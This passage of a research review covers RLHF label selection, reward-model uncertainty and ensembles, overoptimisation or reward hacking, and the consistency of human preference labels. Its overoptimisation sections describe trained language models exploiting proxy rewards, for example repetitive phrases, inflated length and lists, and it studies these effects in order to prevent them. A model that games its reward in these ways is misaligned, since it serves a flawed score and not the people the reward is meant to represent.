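The results for DeltaQwen suggest that much of the fine-tuning gain doesn't require modelling uncertainty. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the first is better. It uses no labels and no posterior, yet it had the highest fine-tuning score. However, it produced the worst reward model in the table and did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training methods. They did not test a rule that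 pairs the responses with the highest and lowest single estimates of the reward. Such a test would show how much DRTS and DeltaUCB gain from modelling uncertainty.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence with human labels. The method generates several responses to each prompt and uses one fixed reward model to estimate, for each pair, the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The variance of these probabilities is near zero when the model scores the responses about equally and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model predicts a clear winner in most pairs. This variance reflects how much the responses differ under one reward model, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which concerns differences between plausible reward functions.

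They proved that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, calculated with the rewards implied by the current language model. Prompts with almost no variance therefore barely change the model. Training on the 10 percent of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset. This suggests that a project could label far fewer prompts if it already has a reward model good enough for choosing them.

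### Choosing which prompts need a label

Another way to save labels is to skip prompts for which the reward model can already predict the answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes ADPO, a 2024 method that asks for feedback only when its estimate of the reward gap is poor. ADPO matched DPO with half as many queries.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble both to decide which prompts need a label and to label the rest. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of the ensemble votes for the one with the highest predicted reward. If v is a response's share of the votes, the disagreement is

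−Σ v · ln v

This is zero if the vote is unanimous and 0.69 if it splits evenly between two responses. The program divides each batch into high- and low-disagreement prompts at the threshold that separates the two groups most clearly.

For a high-disagreement prompt, the program picks one response by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the response for which the ensemble is most uncertain about the reward gap. An outside reward model labels the pair. For a low-disagreement prompt, the program picks the pair about which the ensemble is most confident and uses the ensemble's own prediction as the label. These labels train only the language model, because training the ensemble on its own predictions could reinforce its mistakes. The program also discards pairs for which the ensemble members predict close to 50–50 odds.

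With up to 30,000 paid labels, AERO had higher win rates than ordinary online DPO on language models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also beat SEA, an earlier method that uses an ensemble to choose responses, though by a smaller margin. The experiments also included a model with 8 billion parameters, but only in one run. The advantage over online DPO may come partly from the additional pairs that the ensemble labels for free. That is still a benefit of modelling uncertainty, because deciding which of the ensemble's predictions to trust requires an estimate of their uncertainty.

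Uncertainty can also be part of the training objective. Zhang and colleagues add their bonus for poorly covered comparisons to online DPO. The bonus encourages the language model to produce unfamiliar responses. They report better results than other exploration methods achieve with the same amount of feedback.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different savings:

| Study | Source of labels | Baseline | Measure | Result |
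| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gleave and Irving | People | Random pairs from a pool | Accuracy on new pairs | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | People | Random pairs from a pool | Log-likelihood of new choices | 33% or 68% fewer labels |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model | Two ordinary responses | Win rate of best of 100 | About 90% fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | Offline training | Win rate after training | Over 90% fewer labels |
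| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random pairs, online | Win rate and standard tests | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Random pairs from 30 models | Standard tests | Worse or much better, depending on the rule |
| Singhal and colleagues | Reward model | Online DPO and active methods | Win rate after training | Higher win rate for the same labels |

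The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. The largest saving, over 90 percent, includes the benefit of switching from offline to online training. Oh and colleagues trained both of their methods online, so their comparison could show only the effect of selection.

How the language model learns from the labels probably also matters. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs by choice variance and did better than with random pairs, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used the similar InfoMax rule for fine-tuning and did worse than with random selection. In the first study, the labels improved a reward model, which then picked pairs with a large gap in predicted reward to train the language model. In the second, the language model trained directly on the uncertain pairs. An informative label is more useful when a reward model can generalize from it to other responses.

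This does not explain why Oh and colleagues' rule failed, since it selected responses with large reward gaps for training. It may have failed because all the responses came from the same language model. They probably differed much less in quality than responses from 30 models of different sizes, and the language model's own estimates of those differences may have been unreliable.

In several of the studies, the model that supplied the labels also judged the final responses, so a high win rate may partly reflect that model's peculiar preferences. Melikidze and colleagues used separate tests, but more than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection in fine-tuning came from one of them, AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as judge.

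The largest savings all come from simulated labels. The simulators used by Dwaracherla and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues include noise, and Dwaracherla's gives the same answer to a repeated question only about 62 percent of the time. But both follow the same Bradley–Terry model that the reward models assume. Among the experiments that chose questions by uncertainty about the reward, only the two on summaries used human labels. In one, this method saved no labels, and in the other it saved a third on data like the training data, partly because of a rule for avoiding duplicates.

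## Language models: does modelling uncertainty prevent overoptimisation?

A reward model fitted to many thousands of comparisons still makes errors, and training a language model on it favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. Overoptimisation means that the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires true quality to fall as the score rises.

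Yang and colleagues give an extreme example of overoptimisation. After long training, a language model responded to a prompt asking for a company that gives back to the community with a string of phrases like "ensure quality and quality". Its reward model scored this response 7.1, while a much larger reward model scored it −0.9. A possible remedy is to use a posterior over reward functions to lower the reward of any response that plausible reward functions score differently.

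### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

People would have to judge a very large number of responses to show exactly when quality starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90 percent of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

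The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, they measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n selection this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

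where a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. It implies that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. If best-of-19 gave the highest quality, for example, best-of-8,100 would be no better than a single random response.

Larger proxies and more labels reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more. Penalising the divergence during reinforcement learning, a standard precaution, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

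### Noise and extrapolation

Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected gold score then rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

for every extra point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. The proxy exaggerates progress, but more optimisation never does harm.

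Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that length is always good, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data. Any useful measure of uncertainty must be larger for such answers than for ordinary ones, because subtracting the same penalty from every response would leave their ranking unchanged.

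### Deriving a pessimistic reward

RLHF usually maximises

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ initial model)

where β sets the strength of the divergence penalty. The best possible model multiplies the initial probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. This requires a single reward r for each response, but a probabilistic reward model gives a distribution p(r).

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious replacement for r by imagining an adversary who may swap p for a less favourable distribution q. The adversary pays for the change in proportion to its size, so the pessimistic reward is

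minimum over q of: (average of r under q) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

To find the minimum, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define q\*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

(average of r under q) + β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · KL(q ‖ q\*) − β · ln Z

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary's best choice is therefore q\*, and the pessimistic reward is

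−β · ln E[exp(−r/β)]

If r is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the pessimistic reward becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose β = 2 and a language model can give two responses. The first has a mean reward of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, so its pessimistic reward is 3.0 − 4/4 = 2.0. The second has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its pessimistic reward is 2.5 − 0.25/4 = 2.44, which makes it the better choice. If the initial model gives both equally often, training on the means would make the first 1.28 times as common as the second, while training on the pessimistic rewards would make it 0.80 times as common.

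Reversing the signs gives an optimistic reward, β · ln E[exp(r/β)], which equals μ + σ²/(2β) when r is normally distributed. The first response then scores 4.0 and the second 2.56. This version suits exploration, as in the optimistic schemes for collecting labels.

### Average, minimum and variance penalty

Before this derivation, researchers used simpler rules. They averaged an ensemble's rewards, took the lowest one, or subtracted a multiple λ of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show how all three relate to the pessimistic reward. The pessimistic reward approaches the average as β grows, because the adversary is penalised more for changing the distribution, and approaches the minimum as β approaches zero, because that penalty disappears. If the rewards are normally distributed, the pessimistic reward equals the average minus the variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β).

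If four reward models in an ensemble of five give a response a score of 4 and the fifth gives it −1, the mean score is 3, the variance is 4 and the minimum is −1.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

With β = 0.25, the normal formula gives a reward far below the lowest reward from any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the formula for small ensembles, because a few models give little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent with five models.

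The derivation also seems to remove the need to tune λ, but only because it uses the same β for the adversary and for the penalty on the language model. Hahami and colleagues did this for simplicity and say the two could differ. In the experiments described next, β was often 0.01, so the formula would set λ to 50, but the researchers used λ values between 0.1 and 0.5.

### Ensembles with simulated labels

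In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three rules using Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

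In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent over single proxies, and by about 75 percent with reversed labels. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when labels were reversed, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small divergence penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it. Preventing it with a single proxy required β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

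Percentage gains in a reward depend on where its zero point is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the ensemble's final responses had a higher gold score than those from a single proxy when 25 percent of labels were reversed.

| Size of each proxy | Optimisation | Average | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
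| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the gain. The penalty matters more in reinforcement learning, probably because training can move the language model much further from the data than selection can. Consistent with this, with reversed labels the disagreement among the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the average, but by only about 20 percent with a variance penalty.

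Ordinary validation would not have identified the proxies vulnerable to overoptimisation. The proxy with the worst loss on held-out comparisons was not overoptimised, while some with better losses were.

### Ensembles with human labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Like Gleave and Irving, they suspected that copies of one pretrained model are too similar. At each of three sizes, they therefore pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

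For summaries of Reddit posts, they used the largest reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. A larger T5 reward model compared the winners with ordinary responses from the initial model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

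Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately therefore helped more than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Averaging the members' scores was usually best or close to best, and taking the minimum was usually worse than the other rules. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training score rose, most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Overoptimisation appeared greater when the judge was a PaLM 2 model that had not seen the preference data than when it was the T5 model. Experiments that use a gold or larger reward model as the judge may therefore underestimate overoptimisation when the judge shares errors with the proxies.

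### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with variance 1. A single model's error then has variance 2, and the average of five models has variance 1.2. Adding more models can't bring it below 1. The shared part adds nothing to the ensemble's disagreement, so if all five models overrate a response by the same amount, even the lowest of their scores is too high.

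Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors in trained language models. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about 50 percent of the assistant's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

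These tests used the ensemble's average, so they do not directly show how the minimum or a variance penalty would perform. Only three of the five individual models raised the share of lists to about 50 percent, so a more cautious rule might have limited that error. It would probably have helped less with the shorter factual summaries, because all five models rewarded them.

Coste and colleagues' reversed labels do not test for this problem, because random reversals do not consistently favour any feature. People and pretrained models, however, may consistently overrate length or formatting.

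### Uncertainty that grows away from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend studying methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data. They cite Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process model, whose distance kernel keeps the variance high for unfamiliar responses.

A Laplace approximation offers some of this protection without a distance kernel. Suppose a response's reward is proportional to its length L, with a mean weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for that weight. The reward has mean L and variance 0.25·L², so with β = 2 the pessimistic reward is

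L − L²/16

This peaks at a length of 8 and falls to zero at 16. But if the standard deviation of the weight were only 0.05, the peak would be at 800. Many labels that favour slightly longer answers can make the weight this certain, even if people would dislike answers ten times as long. The variance then correctly describes uncertainty about the weight but omits the possibility that the reward stops being proportional to length.

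Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation on low-rank adapters in best-of-n selection, with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Their proxy had 70 million parameters and the gold model 7 billion. With a single best-fit proxy, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or of the standard deviation considerably reduced this decline, and both penalties performed similarly. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single proxy, and combining it with the Laplace approximation improved the results further. Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but they present results for the method only in best-of-n.

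### One worst case for all responses

Penalising each response separately for uncertainty can be more pessimistic than any single reward function would be. Suppose the labels contain no information about a feature that is +1 for one response and −1 for another. Both rewards are uncertain, so both responses are penalised. But any weight on this feature that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount, so their average reward is not uncertain.

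Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this idea in a method called AdvPO. It considers every setting of the last layer's weights within a confidence region and trains the language model on the one that makes its responses look worst relative to a set of reference responses. If g is the average embedding of the model's responses minus that of the references, the penalty is

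b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where b is the size of the region and M summarises the embeddings in the preference data. The averages come before the square root, so opposite uncertainties can cancel.

However, M has a weakness because it sums the embeddings of individual responses rather than the differences between the two embeddings in each pair. If both responses in every pair contain lists, M treats lists as familiar, although no comparison has shown whether people like them.

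In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, AdvPO prevented the fall in gold score that occurred with ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and compared the final responses. They used human labelling as well as GPT-4 because GPT-4's choices depended on the order of the responses. The table gives AdvPO's wins, ties and losses in percent.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
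| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| Ensemble of three with a penalty on each response | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

For summaries, much of AdvPO's large advantage over ordinary PPO came from the high-quality reference responses. The second row better isolates the benefit of pessimism and shows a smaller but still clear advantage. The comparison with the ensemble is less informative because its members had 3 billion parameters each, while AdvPO's reward model had 7 billion.

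### Changing the prior

Another approach is to make the reward model less likely to learn superficial features. The model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* builds each reward from non-negative hidden factors, with a prior that favours using only a few. The aim is to separate features such as length from content quality, so that training can reduce the weight on the superficial features.

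On a benchmark in which the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the new one. Accuracy on these pairs improved by only 2.7 percentage points, to about 36 percent, so the new model still scored the worse response higher most of the time. In best-of-n tests with n up to 405, the quality of the new model's choices, as judged by a gold model, held steady, while the quality of the ordinary model's choices fell. Choosing from 405 responses is much weaker optimisation than choosing from 12,500.

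The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight standard tests for two language models, but the individual scores it lists imply gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the trained model to its starting version 51 percent of the time, with 18 percent ties. Because they compared the trained model only with its starting version, the result cannot show whether an ordinary reward model would have produced the same improvement.

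### New labels during training

Fresh labels can correct an error that every model in an ensemble shares. If training fills half of all responses with lists and people dislike this, new comparisons of those responses will show it. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit for reinforcement learning. If a program divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

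b · d · ln k

This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The formula must fail for very large k. Moving from one stage to four would add about 1.4·b·d.

New labels cannot correct the annotators' own errors. If people consistently choose longer answers because they look more thorough, more comparisons will make the posterior more certain that length is good. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this source of overoptimisation, because their gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

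## How consistent human feedback is when measured

A gold reward model always gives the same response the same score, but people change their answers and disagree with one another. Measured agreement ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance, partly because the tasks differ so much.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied AI assistants that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response for 51 pairs (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

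This pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that reversals should become rarer as the reward gap grows. But the sample is small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Some of the 24 changed answers may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so people might be less consistent on typical pairs.

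If every pair had the same reward gap, a repeat rate of 68 percent would mean that people chose their preferred response 80 percent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and that the gap was 1.39. Repeat rates also limit how well any reward model can predict people's choices. With a repeat rate of 74 percent, even a model with everyone's exact reward function would predict only 74 to 85 percent of the answers, depending on how the noise varies between pairs. On pairs with a strong preference, the paper's reward model predicted 72.8 percent of new participants' choices, and a language model acting as judge predicted 59.6 percent.

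People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. However, these ratings did not measure preferences, and random ratings would fall within one point of each other about half the time.

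Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI responses is switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of these comparisons, the program showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They did not report the swap in 91 percent of the 200 cases, and some cited details from the rejected response as their reasons. Wu concludes that preferences in RLHF depend on how researchers elicit them.

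A person may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one after reading both again, so the 91 percent is not an error rate for labels. An ordinary labelling project also records the original choice, so forgetting it later would not corrupt the data.

### Asking different people

Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset is an early collection of human comparisons for training language models. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Wu's own participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1 percent of pairs. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study cited by Wu, found that annotators' preferences diverged on over 30 percent of examples, for systematic reasons as well as random noise.

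Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are clear. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs using a detailed protocol. All three agreed on 70 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967.

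A correlation between two people's scores can be roughly converted to an agreement rate if the scores are normally distributed. Two people whose scores have a correlation of 0.967 would put two randomly chosen responses in the same order 92 percent of the time. An agreement rate of 63 percent corresponds to a correlation of only 0.40. The range of quality among the responses may explain much of this difference, since people can easily rank a set that ranges from excellent to useless.

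People who want the same things can still disagree when they compare options. If two people share a reward function and both answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, they agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. An agreement rate of 63 percent could therefore come entirely from random errors. To distinguish random errors from different preferences, researchers would have to measure how often people agree with each other and how often each person repeats their own answer on the same pairs.

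### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference. They analysed two existing datasets in which people gave scores instead of choosing between options. In PRISM, people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

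For each annotator, the researchers found pairs of similar prompts by comparing their embeddings. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical embeddings. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the score differences within a person.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate | Average difference |
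| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

By this definition, the typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs in PRISM and over a third in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine among ordinary annotators, not just among a few unreliable ones.

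They tested this further on PluriHarms, grouping the prompts by type of harm. For each person and type, they divided the variance of that person's scores by the variance in random groups of their scores. The ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation. In the fitted model, differences between types of harm account for about half of the remaining variance and differences between annotators for only about 11 percent, so removing a few people would not remove most of the inconsistency.

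The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But prompts about the same type of harm can differ in severity. Someone who gives a mild prompt a low score and a severe one a high score has higher variance than someone who scores both high, so the ratio may partly measure strictness.

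### What the similarity measure mixes together

People had good reason for some of the differences counted in the headline rates. The PRISM measure required similar prompts but not similar responses. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same response, so in the other 71 the annotator may have liked one answer more. The PRISM rate is also unclear, because a robustness check with the same similarity threshold lists 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55 percent.

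The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful, so a large difference between the scores can be correct. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The researchers classified a case as strongly inconsistent if the scores differed by more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, or by more than 15 points in the wrong direction in the other four pairs. Of the 673 cases, 78 (11.6 percent) were strongly inconsistent.

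The clearest evidence of inconsistency is 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple factual answer. They attributed another 14 to judgments people formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity was balanced or evasive.

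The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases do not provide a repeat rate. Scores may also vary more than comparisons. Someone could score the same greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next, yet prefer it to a rude reply on both days.

### Cycles

A person's answers form a cycle if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two of the eight possible sets of answers to these three comparisons are cycles, so guessing produces a cycle 25 percent of the time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives a 75 percent chance that random answers are transitive, meaning that they don't form a cycle.

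The Bradley–Terry model also produces cycles. If the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, then 12.7 percent of triples are cycles, split equally between the two directions. The split is equal for any rewards under this model, and approximately equal under the probit model. Occasional cycles are therefore compatible with a reward function, unless they mostly run in one direction.

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such cycles in choices between gambles, where a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that individual preferences can be intransitive.

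*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) points out that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their ranking is transitive at every moment. In its example, an academic always prefers the nearest meeting place but teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the rankings of places A, B and C on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks, the academic chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

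If people always choose according to some strict ranking, which may change between choices, their choice probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every three options. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies that broke this rule, but only one broke it by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. The gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $28 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40, and the researchers added two new sets of gambles. Only 2 of the 54 tests found a significant violation, both from the same student, and about three could occur by chance. *Risky decision making* notes that other recent studies also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

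Cycles were still fairly common in the individual answers. Based on the counts for the 18 students, about 11 percent of triples were cycles in each of the two sets of cash gambles, and 3 percent in the gambles for gift certificates.

The reanalysis supports transitive rankings that can change from one choice to the next, which is a weaker claim than one fixed reward function plus random errors. If rankings change, the majority choices can form a cycle, which the Bradley–Terry model and the usual probit model rule out. For the academic's choices, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three places the same reward and predicts that each place in a pair will be chosen 50 percent of the time. A 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found only one significant violation in Tversky's data of the requirement that majority choices form a ranking, so most of those participants could still have had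 a fixed ranking. Neither reanalysis tested the stricter requirement that the reward gaps add up.

### Using response times to test for intransitive preferences

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) argues that noise and changing rankings cannot explain all cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. The method relies on people usually deciding faster when their preference is stronger. It infers that a person prefers x to y only if, for every length of time t, the person chose x within t at least as often as y, and more often for some t.

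In the meeting-place example, suppose the nearest place has a reward of 2, the next 1 and the farthest 0. A's reward is 1 higher than B's on two days, and B's is 2 higher than A's on the third, so the academic chooses B fastest. The method therefore does not infer a preference for A over B, even though the academic chooses A two thirds of the time.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments, in which 60 and 30 people chose between gambles. Among the sequences of gambles for which every preference could be inferred with the method, an average of 19.2 percent were intransitive in the first experiment and 13.8 percent in the second. People often accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small increases in the chance of winning, but preferred the first gamble in the series to the last when comparing the two directly.

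These percentages cover only the sequences for which the method could infer every preference, which were 21 percent of those in the larger experiment and 54 percent in the smaller one. The theorem behind the method also assumes that the distributions of response times are known, but people made at most 48 choices per pair in the first experiment and 20 in the second, so sampling error may have produced some of the apparent violations. Similar cycles could arise when people compare AI responses that are slightly shorter but slightly less accurate, but both experiments used only gambles.

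### Position, wording and other influences

In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four AI responses shown in random positions on the screen. If position had no effect, each would have won about 25 percent of the time, but the shares were 24.1, 23.2, 24.1 and 28.6 percent. Only the last position had a significant advantage, with an odds ratio of 1.19, which is equivalent to adding 0.17 to a response's reward in a Bradley–Terry model. The language models that simulated these users had a much stronger bias in the opposite direction, choosing the first position 33.8 percent of the time and the last 15.0 percent.

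Position can matter much more when the options are nearly identical. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

Ghafouri and colleagues' three equivalent prompt pairs provide evidence about wording. The same person's two scores differed by at most 15 points in 70.8 percent of cases, but by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent. Two of the pairs show different patterns:

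| Topic of the equivalent prompts | Average scores | Differences over 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The individual differences almost cancel out for the app, as random errors would, but one wording raised the average for the reactor by 15 points. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing automatic shutdown.

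The effects of length and style are harder to classify as errors. A reward model that Wu trained on HH-RLHF labels gave somewhat higher rewards to longer responses (a correlation of 0.16), but longer responses may also have been more useful. In *PRISM-X*, people were more likely to favour specific or sycophantic responses, and the preference for specific ones may be something a reward model should learn.

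Fatigue is difficult to isolate because time and experience change together, as they did in Baek and colleagues' elbow study.

### Which patterns count as random noise

The Bradley–Terry and probit models can represent independent reversals that become rarer as the reward gap grows. The overall share of choices is not enough to show that the reversals are of this kind. Suppose A wins 80 percent of comparisons with B across a large group. Three explanations give the same share but different rates of agreement:

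| Why A wins 80 percent of the time | Same person, same day | Same person, another day | Two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has the same reward function and makes random errors | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Four people in five always prefer A, and the fifth always prefers B | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Each person prefers A on a random four days in five | 100% | 68% | 68% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives A a reward 1.39 higher than B's in all three cases. Only the first case fully matches the model's assumptions. A project that collects only one label per pair cannot tell the three cases apart.

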